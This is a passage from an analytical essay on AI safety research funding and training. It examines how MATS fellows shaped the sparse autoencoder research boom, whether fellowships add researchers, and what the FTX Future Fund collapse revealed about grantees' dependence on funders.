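There is a much stronger case that fellowships multiplied the number of people working on the method. A training run in the study by Cunningham and colleagues took less than an hour on a single graphics card. Nanda contributed an outside replication to *Towards Monosemanticity* and published two trained autoencoders, his code and a tutorial. A newcomer could therefore produce a paper with ten weeks and a mentor, and MATS provided almost exactly that support.

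MATS lists 35 papers for its summer 2024 cohort. Eleven of them, or 31%, study or use sparse autoencoders, and Nanda co-wrote five of those. Arthur Conmy, another DeepMind researcher who mentored fellows, co-wrote two more. The remaining four came from other groups, and David Bau co-wrote one of them, on chess and Othello models.

There is no good total of sparse autoencoder papers to compare these eleven with. They equal about 4% of the 257 interpretability preprints from 2024 in the July 2026 dataset. If we assume, without data, that a third of the 257 were about sparse autoencoders, the eleven would equal 13% of those. The eleven came from one of MATS's two cohorts that year. A few may have come out after 2024, so these figures show only the rough size of MATS's contribution.

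Counting hours gives a similar result. The summer cohort had about 90 fellows for ten weeks. If the share working on sparse autoencoders matched the share of papers on them, about 28 fellows did, for a total of five to six years of full-time work. That is roughly a tenth of a year's work in the 50 or so full-time mechanistic interpretability jobs that Anthropic had estimated, though most fellows were less experienced.

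Fellows also helped develop the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI produced five of them, and MATS fellows co-wrote the papers on the other three.

However, the fellows' papers were not the most influential. The eleven papers have 346 citations in total on MATS's list. A single paper by other fellows in the cohort, which found that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, has 389. That paper was also an interpretability study with Nanda as an author, but it did not depend on sparse autoencoders.

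Shared tools made it even easier to start working on sparse autoencoders. SAELens is a software library for training and loading autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a feature and see which texts activate it. According to MATS, one of its summer 2024 fellows co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, provides a set of tests and more than 200 public autoencoders to run them on. At least six of its 15 authors had been MATS fellows. MATS's donors therefore helped pay to train some of the people behind these tools, but it is unclear who covered the rest of the cost.

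These counts show how much fellows did, not how much MATS added. Some fellows would have studied sparse autoencoders without the programme.

### Who chose the direction?

The mentors had more influence on the direction of the research than the funders. MATS chose its mentors first and then let them select fellows for their own projects. For the winter of 2023–24, Nanda's applicants took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and admission depended partly on the results.

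Nanda shared his interests with his employer, Google DeepMind. Its interpretability team said in an update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science behind them. Donors were paying for fellows to work on an agenda that a company had already adopted, and the fellows gave DeepMind's researchers extra labor and ideas.

In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows, 52% of the presentations featured interpretability. MATS's staff thought the whole field had only about 500 technical researchers, so they knew they could steer it by accident. They decided to reduce interpretability's dominance and support more work on AI governance.

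The change hardly shows in the next cohort's papers. By a fairly generous count, 17 of the 35 (49%) concern interpretability. Presentations and papers are different measures, and interpretability projects may be quicker to publish than governance research. Still, a programme has to change its mentors to change its fellows' subjects, and MATS kept several mentors who worked on interpretability.

Open Philanthropy had less influence on the choice of method. Olah's section of its 2021 call for proposals did not prescribe sparse autoencoders, and by early 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for alternatives to them.

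### The negative results of 2025

Most early studies judged a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders were also useful for probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of their features should learn faster and make fewer mistakes.

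The researchers collected 113 datasets and compared probes built from features against five standard methods that use the raw activations. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on a validation set, once with the feature probes available and once without, then compared the two choices on new examples. With plenty of data, they chose the feature probe for 14 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than when the feature probes weren't available. The feature probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some training labels were wrong.

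Features can be misleading. In one test, a feature that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had a 99% chance of ranking an English text with the phrase above one without it. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, and the chance fell to 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Several apparent successes disappeared when the researchers improved the competing methods. The feature probes beat the standard ones on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last word of a text. That share rose to 19.6% when the feature probes could use every word, but fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the standard probes the same advantage. Kantamneni and Engels, who did the work as MATS fellows in Nanda's group, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

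In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe based on a single autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples. A probe based on about 20 features learned them but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

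Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations, and it too did worse on the new jailbreaks. This suggests that the autoencoders had lost information needed for the task. The team gave lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had over-invested in them. It did not give up on the method entirely. The features had helped it notice, for example, that harmful and harmless prompts in its data were formatted differently, which a probe could have relied on.

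Another study, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), tested untrained networks and cast doubt on the automatic scores that many papers relied on. According to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, automatic interpretation appeared to work just as well on these networks as on trained ones. agarriga thinks this probably reflects the weakness of automatic scoring more than a problem with the autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling a model's weights. When they read the features themselves, they found many that responded to a single word and could make little sense of the others.

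### What has happened since

Interest in interpretability did not collapse, and the number of preprints more than doubled in 2025. Anthropic kept building on sparse autoencoders and used a closely related method in its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that year.

One known fault of sparse autoencoders is that those with many features often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, leaving gaps in what the broad one covers. To prevent this, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains a small set of features to rebuild the activations on its own, a larger set containing the small one to do the same, and so on. In SAEBench it did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures but much better at keeping different concepts apart, and its lead grew as the autoencoders got larger. Smith and colleagues called it an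 optimistic sign.

Others returned to the basic problem that nobody knows which features a real model has. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates artificial data with known features, as Conjecture did in 2022, but on a larger scale and with more realistic relations between the features. David Chanin was a MATS fellow, so the programme was still supporting work on the method after DeepMind had turned to other subjects. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still calls the method popular, but notes that it is hard to tell whether it recovers anything meaningful.

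### Did fellows make the boom too big, or end it sooner?

Fellowships may have led the field to put too much work into sparse autoencoders. Five new designs appeared between May and July 2024, and fellows co-wrote the papers on two of them. SAEBench later found that better results on the usual measures did not reliably make an autoencoder more useful, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing from the first design to the last. Fellows need a publishable result within a few months, and a small change to a popular method is one of the safest ways to get one. If a mentor with many fellows misjudges a research direction, several projects can also repeat the mistake.

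The same fellows did much of the work that exposed the method's limits. Of the eleven papers from summer 2024, four propose new designs or training criteria, four test how well autoencoders work, and three use them to study or steer a model. In one of the tests, researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Removing several topics at once had side effects similar to or worse than those of an existing technique. Another test showed that a feature for "Einstein" could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so features were not the basic units some researchers had hoped for. Braun, Taylor and colleagues, whose team included a MATS fellow, had warned in 2024 that autoencoders might learn more about the data than about how the network works.

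These results probably influenced DeepMind. Smith and colleagues write that their own probing results would not have been enough to make them change course. They cite three outside studies with negative findings. MATS fellows wrote two of these, the probing study and the one on dangerous biology. Without the fellows, DeepMind might have continued for some months longer. It could also have had its own staff run similar tests, since Nanda and Conmy supervised much of this work and already had doubts.

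The companies would have produced a boom without the fellowships, because they had the largest models and had published most of the early designs. Fellows made the boom larger, especially in mid-2024, when some of their work was on small improvements that turned out to matter little. But they also published their failures. Redwood Research had left most of its disappointing results from 2022 unpublished, so other groups could learn little from those results.

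MATS's application files could show how much of this the programme caused. If most of the fellows who worked on sparse autoencoders had asked to do so before they met a mentor, MATS mainly supported people who were already interested in the topic. If they had applied with other plans, their mentors redirected them to it.

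## Do fellowships add researchers or select people who would have come anyway?

MATS, whose fellows wrote many of the sparse autoencoder papers, is the largest test case for what fellowships do for AI safety. It offered places to 126 of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Because MATS is so selective, its alumni's success is weak evidence of the program's effect.

### What fellows receive and who pays

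In summer 2025, MATS gave each fellow ten weeks with a mentor in Berkeley, a stipend, an office, housing, travel and computing. Some fellows could stay for another 6 to 12 months. By 2026 MATS had lengthened the main programme to 12 weeks and was also running it in London.

According to MATS, its 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 shared 20 mentors. Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025, and the summer 2026 cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of applications grew less steadily. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the following winter and 2,210 for summer 2026.

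Open Philanthropy paid for most of this growth through many separate grants. It gave $1.5 million for the third cohort in November 2022 and later $1.2 million for the fourth. Its best-known grant of 2024 was $3.4 million (Open Philanthropy, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024). *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) lists another $2.4 million for the same two cohorts, paid through a different nonprofit. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (Good Ventures, 2024) adds $0.7 million so that up to ten mentors and fellows could continue their research. The 2024 total was about $6.5 million, nearly twice the best-known grant.

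Open Philanthropy's 2025 award to MATS is usually reported as about $23.6 million. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11.8 million that July, almost exactly half, so the rest was probably due later. Including other grants, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supplied $20.0 million of the $20.9 million in cash that MATS received in 2025, or 96%.

### How MATS chooses fellows

MATS picks its mentors before its fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers offered to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. It asks a range of experts which research directions are most promising and uses their answers to decide how many fellows each mentor gets.

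Until 2026, each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS ran the first rounds centrally, as its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the remaining 1,991. For experimental research, the score was 50% research skill, 35% technical skill and 15% soft skills. The 804 who got through applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed many of them and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 and waitlisted the other 63.

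MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also examined how well applications predict the ratings that mentors later give fellows. Applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. MATS concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". These figures cover only people who got in, and applications would probably explain more of the variation across the whole pool. Still, the figures suggest that the last few people admitted differ little from the first few turned away.

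### What former fellows report

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, about 157 people, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, 78% in total. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

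The share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS was also 78%. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so this is presumably 78% of about 49 people. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

Combining "possibly" with "probably" makes the answer hard to use. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication depended on MATS and "probably" means 75%. If 60 of the 78 percentage points were "possibly", MATS would be responsible for about 29% of the publications. If 60 were "probably", it would be responsible for about 50%. Both estimates also depend on alumni being able to judge what they would have done otherwise.

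In addition, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. One respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. This is a clear report of redirection, but a count of placements would include it simply as a success.

In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People that motivated may well have found their own way into the field, so this is some evidence that MATS selects people who would have come anyway. But it is stronger evidence that they would have joined MATS without the stipend than that they would have entered the field without MATS. They might have been willing to join unpaid because good mentors are hard to find elsewhere, and 72% of alumni said that mentorship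 was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value. Someone willing to work unpaid for ten weeks may also be unable to spend a year looking for another way in.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and that alumni's views on what MATS did for them are subjective. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

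The 2025 results are also inconsistent. MATS's summary says 50–80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, are at AI safety organisations, but its table, which covers 106 of them, gives 83–100%. Across all cohorts in the table, 95% are at an AI safety organisation and 81% are at a frontier AI company, so at least three quarters would have to be at both. A safety team inside a company might count as both, but an error in sorting the answers seems more likely. The summary also ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of the programme, but in the table, 32 people named skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 connections.

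### An audit of 17 programmes

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI to find their published claims and checked each figure against the live page. None of the 17 had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

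BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertised that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which runs on at most $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The auditor thought rigour seemed to fall as funding rose. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, suggested instead that AI Safety Camp needed the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. Both explanations could be true, and if Kidd is right, donors have given the larger programmes little reason to measure their effects.

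The audit covered only what programmes had published, so one of them could have a good comparison that it has not released. ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17 audited, published an impact assessment in response to the audit. It had previously used the assessment only to apply for funding. The assessment included a response rate and a cost per outcome but no comparison group, which ML4Good hoped to add for its next cohort.

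### A near-miss study and its obstacles

The auditor proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, as economists have done with research grants. The main outcome would be whether a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Much of this information is on LinkedIn and in publication lists, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their application scores for research.

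One obstacle is the size of the cohorts. Suppose researchers compare *n* people on each side of the line, and a share *p* of the near misses end up in AI safety. The smallest difference they could reliably detect is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where 2.8 corresponds to the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm). With the 63 people on MATS's 2026 waiting list, 63 of those who got offers, and *p* at one half, *d* is 25 percentage points. MATS could raise a near miss's chance of entering the field from 50% to 65%, which would be a large effect, and the study would probably miss it. Pooling six groups of that size would reduce *d* to about 10 points. The auditor therefore wants programmes to combine their data, although the result would then be an average across different programmes.

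MATS's procedure also makes it hard to compare similar applicants who did and didn't get a place. The only cutoff based on a common score decides who may apply to mentors. MATS (2026) found that mentors almost never rank the people who barely clear it, so nearly everyone close to that cutoff, on either side, ends up without a place. Places are decided later, when each mentor's group makes its own ranking, so researchers would have to compare people within those short rankings.

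Near misses can also apply again or join another programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes, found that over 10% did another fellowship after their first. If many near misses later do a fellowship, comparing fellows with them would understate the effect of fellowships as a whole.

The other obstacle is that a few fellows may produce most of the value. An ML4Good staff member guessed that the best three participants in a camp of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study would have nobody to compare those three with. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to marginal applicants.

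Her answer works for entry into the field but less well for what people do once there. If one fellow in a cohort of 60 accounts for half its impact, a 10% increase in that person's productivity is worth as much as a 10% increase in everyone else's. Whether a study could capture this depends on whether programmes can recognise such people in advance. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers, the two who had performed best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some future top performers are therefore probably near the cutoff, but with only one or two in a cohort, the result could depend on which side they happen to fall.

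### Would someone else have taken the job?

A perfect near-miss study would still answer only half of the question. Suppose a MATS alumna who would otherwise have become a software engineer gets a research job at METR. If METR would have hired an equally good runner-up, the fellowship has changed who does the work without adding any. (If the runner-up then takes another safety job, someone else may lose out there.) The number of researchers a fellowship adds is therefore closer to

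$$\text{researchers added} = N \times a \times b$$

where *N* is the number of fellows who get jobs in the field, *a* is the share of them who would not otherwise have entered it, and *b* is the share of those people's jobs that nobody equally good would have filled.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 fellows find jobs in AI safety, *a* is 30% and *b* is 50%. The programme has then added 12 researchers. Open Philanthropy's $5.8 million for the two cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2024–25 comes to about $34,000 for each of roughly 170 fellows, before other donors' contributions. At $34,000 per fellow, each placement costs $42,500 and each added researcher costs about $283,000. That might still be good value, but donors can't calculate the cost per added researcher from placement rates alone.

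Nobody has published an estimate of *b* for AI safety, and the evidence on how scarce researchers are is mixed. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, thinks it mainly lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and expects research programmes to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. With that many junior researchers available, *b* could be low for junior posts. Kidd agrees that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. But in winter 2024–25, mentors were willing to take more than twice as many fellows as MATS had places for, so the shortage must be of mentors MATS rates highly.

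The formula fits some fellows badly. A founder creates jobs instead of taking one, and the 29% of respondents who did independent research in 2024 did not take a post from anyone, though they may have competed for grants. A fellowship can also help employers find good candidates faster, which has some value even when *b* is zero. The most direct way to estimate *b* is to ask hiring managers, when they hire an alumnus, whom they would have chosen otherwise. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, has come closest to this by reporting 15 placements in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

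### MATS's replies

Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not expect every hire to depend on it. He added that the best applicants would take a full-time safety job instead if they could get one. That is good evidence that fellows benefit from MATS, but it doesn't show how much sooner they start their careers, which is the effect MATS says it wants. A near-miss study could measure that by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find a first job.

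Kidd's case against choosing fellows by lottery is stronger. Mentors volunteer their time and want only the people they have chosen, so MATS could lose its best mentors. Kidd also expects AI as capable as people within a few years and thinks that even slightly worse fellows could do serious harm by wasting top mentors' time. MATS's own finding that fine rankings are mostly guesswork suggests that a lottery among people near the cutoff would reduce quality only slightly, but mentors might still object.

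Neither point counts against a study of past applicants, which would require no change to admissions. Kidd noted that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, but that time has passed for earlier cohorts. MATS already has records from the three cohorts between summer 2024 and summer 2025, which drew about 3,500 applications. It also has some experience with follow-up, having surveyed and interviewed 18 fellows about five months after an extension programme in 2024. For the study, MATS would mainly need to do the same with applicants it rejected.

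Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed but unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. He suspected that they were better than an outsider's would be, because few evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge safety research. That knowledge matters for deciding which research is valuable, but much less for counting who entered the field and when. The funder also has an interest in the answer because it paid for most of the programme. Its large payments in 2025 suggest that it found its own evidence convincing, but nobody else can check whether that evidence included a comparison with people who did not get in.

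## What did the collapse of the FTX Future Fund show about dependence on funders?

The FTX Future Fund, a large AI safety funder, collapsed within days in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to its grantees. Fellowship programmes have not published comparisons with rejected applicants, so the collapse is one of the few chances to see what researchers do when they lose money they were counting on. The few cases outsiders can trace suggest that organisations with several donors lost little, while some individuals had to change their plans. But other funders replaced part of the money, and the collapse also made grants harder to win for people who had never dealt with FTX.

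### Eight months of grants

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. Most of its money came from FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and it planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, as Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had run Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals with Asya Bergal. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy largely agreed on which work mattered.

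By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, describe three ways of choosing them:

| Who chose | All grants | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168, worth $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69, worth $27 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff, from projects they already knew | 25, worth $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |

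The fund gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, grantmaking budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. Most of the AI grants came from regrantors, and most were small. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, received a $5 million regrant. If the fund counted that as an AI grant, the other 59 averaged about $100,000.

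AI received only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund had given AI safety about $32 million by August. At that pace it would have given more than $60 million in a year, which would have put it close to Open Philanthropy. Neither figure separates funding for evaluations from funding for interpretability, though the grantees included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the team that became METR was working.

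The fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Reynolds (2022), *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, they said they were "devastated" that they would probably be unable to honour many of their commitments. They apologised to grantees and offered to answer their questions in a personal capacity.

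### Why the collapse resembles an experiment

When a funder stops paying a group, it has usually made a decision about that group. In October 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy made what it called an exit grant to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit. If CAIS had shrunk afterwards, outsiders could not have told whether the cause was the loss of funding or whatever had led Open Philanthropy to leave.

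The Future Fund lost its money because FTX's customers rushed to withdraw deposits that the exchange no longer had, so weak projects were about as likely to lose their grants as strong ones. But the fund's grantees differed from other AI safety researchers before the collapse, because it had looked for new projects and people changing careers.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing changes instead of levels:

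$$\delta = (\bar{Y}_{T,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{T,\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{C,\text{before}})$$

Here *Y* is an outcome such as the number of researchers in a group, *T* marks the groups that lost their funding, *C* marks the comparison groups, and the bars stand for averages. With invented numbers:

| | Researchers per group, mid-2022 | End of 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
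| Groups that lost FTX money | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Groups without FTX money | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The estimated effect is 1 − 3 = −2, so each group had two fewer researchers than it would have had without the collapse. The groups in the first row still grew, so their growth alone doesn't show this loss. The gap of four researchers at the end of 2023 overstates it, because half of that gap existed before the collapse.

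The estimate depends on assuming that both kinds of group would have added the same number of researchers if FTX had survived. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, groups with FTX money would have gone from four researchers to six, since the comparison groups grew by 50%. The estimated loss would then be one researcher per group instead of two. Several years of earlier data could show which assumption fits better, but many of the fund's grantees had only just started.

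In the real case, *T* would contain AI safety researchers and organisations that lost Future Fund money. These include grantees who never received what the fund had promised, others who had received the money but wanted to return it, and a few who had expected a share of somebody else's grant. *C* could contain people who won grants of similar size in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, SFF or the LTFF and had no FTX money. Future Fund grantees who had already received and safely spent their whole grant would be a closer match, because the same grantmakers chose both groups. But their projects were probably smaller and shorter, since funders tend to pay large grants in instalments.

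### What happened to the grantees

ARC received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set aside the whole amount because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It called the decision particularly straightforward because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters "happy to fill our funding gap". By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs. The loss did not stop its evaluations team from testing GPT-4.

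Open Philanthropy awarded ARC a grant that November, also of $1.25 million. It was for general support over two years and followed a smaller grant in March. Neither Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* nor Open Philanthropy's own description of the grant mentions FTX, so the matching amounts do not establish that one funder replaced the other.

CAIS is a similar case. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records $5.16 million in general support, also awarded in November 2022 without mentioning FTX. CAIS had received money from FTX between May and September. Three further grants, including the exit grant, brought Open Philanthropy's total to about $12.5 million.

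The award dates give only the month, so Open Philanthropy could have decided on both grants before FTX failed. Grants of this size usually take longer than a few weeks to investigate. Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas on 10 November, except for urgent requests and funding that would prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees. Either grant might have fallen under an exception. No source describes either grant as a response to the collapse, so the match is best called a coincidence. For ARC, the match is in both amount and timing, while for CAIS it is only in timing.

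Open Philanthropy labelled some grants as replacements. On 16 November it invited applications from people affected by the collapse who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these causes. It promised to judge them by the same standard as everyone else, while considering the benefits of stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. Applicants could reuse the text they had sent to the Future Fund.

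Tom Goldstein, a professor at the University of Maryland, received $350,000 over three years to study how neural networks generalise to examples they did not see in training. Open Philanthropy states that this money came through the call for FTX grantees, which makes it the clearest replacement grant in AI safety. It is unclear whether the grant matched what the Future Fund had promised Goldstein, because that amount is harder to establish.

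Individuals changing careers received a total of $753,162. The Future Fund had given junior AI safety researchers grants such as $37,500 and $42,600. At an average of $40,000, replacement grants from this money would have covered about 19 people across all the causes in the call. By June, the fund had already made more than 30 grants for training and career changes. The comparison is rough, because some of those grantees had already received their money and Open Philanthropy notes that it lists many of the programme's other recipients, such as organisations, elsewhere.

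Smaller donors helped too. Nonlinear, an AI safety nonprofit, offered grants of under $10,000 as temporary support. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk to replace a Future Fund contest that did not go ahead. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million, while the main prizes in the replacement were between $25,000 and $50,000, according to Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

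The collapse left some people without support. Korbinian Kettnaker had to drop out of a doctoral programme after losing a grant, according to a Reuters investigation reported by PYMNTS (2023). The investigation also found at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. University projects had received more than $13 million in total.

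Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research in 2022 and later became the first author of METR's study of time horizons. The grant may have kept Kwa in the field until METR was hiring, but Kwa might have joined METR without it. People who left AI safety in early 2023 are much harder to find than those who stayed, which makes the collapse look less harmful than it was.

The most interesting grant to follow would be the $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped their open call would attract outsiders, and they listed Levine's application as a notable one in AI. But most of the good applications came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money. A professor keeps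 a salary when a grant fails, but may return to an earlier subject if there is no money to pay students. If Levine and others like him did so after 2022, they had depended on the funding to stay in AI safety.

### Claims on money already paid

Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it. Under American law, a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before it filed, which for FTX began in mid-August. FTX warned recipients that it intended to sue for the return of donations, with interest. Passing the money on to another charity would not protect them.

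FTX's new management tried to recover some of the money. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023) describes an attempt to recover $71 million from FTX's foundation and a related fund for life-science companies. In October 2023, the managers asked a court to make CAIS hand over documents about its payments from FTX. CAIS had rejected their earlier requests, according to the filing quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

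A reader of Open Philanthropy's call suggested that it could promise to cover such claims, which might cost little and would let people keep working. Open Philanthropy did not expect to do this. Another reader pointed out that insurance can provoke the lawsuits it covers, because few people bother to sue a graduate student who has no money unless a wealthy foundation is backing them.

The claims make the effect of the collapse harder to measure because they make it difficult to separate people who lost their funding from people who kept it. A researcher with $40,000 in the bank and a possible legal demand for the same amount might well stop spending. ARC observed that returning money was a harder question for groups that had already spent it on projects they would not otherwise have done. Those groups had depended most on FTX and were the least able to make a public gesture of returning the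 money.

### Why the experiment is a poor one

Replacement funding distorts estimates of dependence the most. Suppose that the groups in the invented example had each been promised $500,000, and that another funder gave each group $400,000 to replace part of it. Each group would then have lost two researchers after a net loss of $100,000. An analyst who overlooked the replacement would think that it takes $250,000 to support a researcher, when the true figure was $50,000. If another donor replaces all the money, the collapse has no visible effect on research, even when every researcher depends entirely on grants.

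The collapse also hurt the comparison groups. When Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky announced the pause, he also said that the standard for new grants would rise. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how his staff had set the new standard. They ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months in the causes covered by the pause, together with some of FTX's, and divided the list into tiers. They would fund any grant as good as those in the top four tiers, and fund fifth-tier grants under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate.

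About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent grant money would have passed the stricter test, or about 70% if the fifth tier counted. Karnofsky put the likely figure at 55%. A researcher who had never applied to the Future Fund could therefore lose out because its grantees were now competing for the same money. If the comparison groups in the example would have reached ten researchers instead of nine without the higher standard, the true effect of the collapse was −3, and the estimate of −2 understates the loss.

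Even that correction would be hard to make, because FTX was only one reason for the change. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and a source of Open Philanthropy's wealth, had fallen, and more people were seeking money. Open Philanthropy named both factors in November, so it would probably have become stricter even if FTX had survived. Karnofsky expected its total spending on these causes to stay flat or rise, with more applicants competing for it.

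ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, 20 days after the Future Fund's staff resigned. It brought AI safety new attention, new donors and more jobs at companies. Difference-in-differences removes such a shock if it affects both groups equally, but there is reason to doubt that it did. Many of the Future Fund's AI grantees were students and people early in their careers, who could move into a company more easily than an established professor. If half of them took safety jobs in industry in 2023, the collapse would appear to have driven them out of the field in a count of independent researchers, but to have done no harm in a count of everyone working on AI safety.

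Besides losing the FTX money, some grantees may have lost other donors because of their association with the scandal. Bankman-Fried had been the best-known donor in effective altruism, and newspapers spent weeks asking whether the movement's ideas had encouraged him.

### Losing one funder while another remains

Even a perfect version of this study would not show whether AI safety depends on philanthropy, because the Future Fund failed while Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF were all still making grants. Open Philanthropy was also larger than the Future Fund had ever been. If Open Philanthropy had failed instead, its grantees would have had no larger donor to turn to, and the LTFF would have lost much of its own income at the same time.

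Some of the Future Fund's work was also unusually easy to replace. Beckstead and colleagues expected that the best projects their staff already knew about "would largely get funded anyway", and found nothing to change their minds. They thought regranting was different because most of the regrants seemed to fund opportunities that the staff would not otherwise have heard of.

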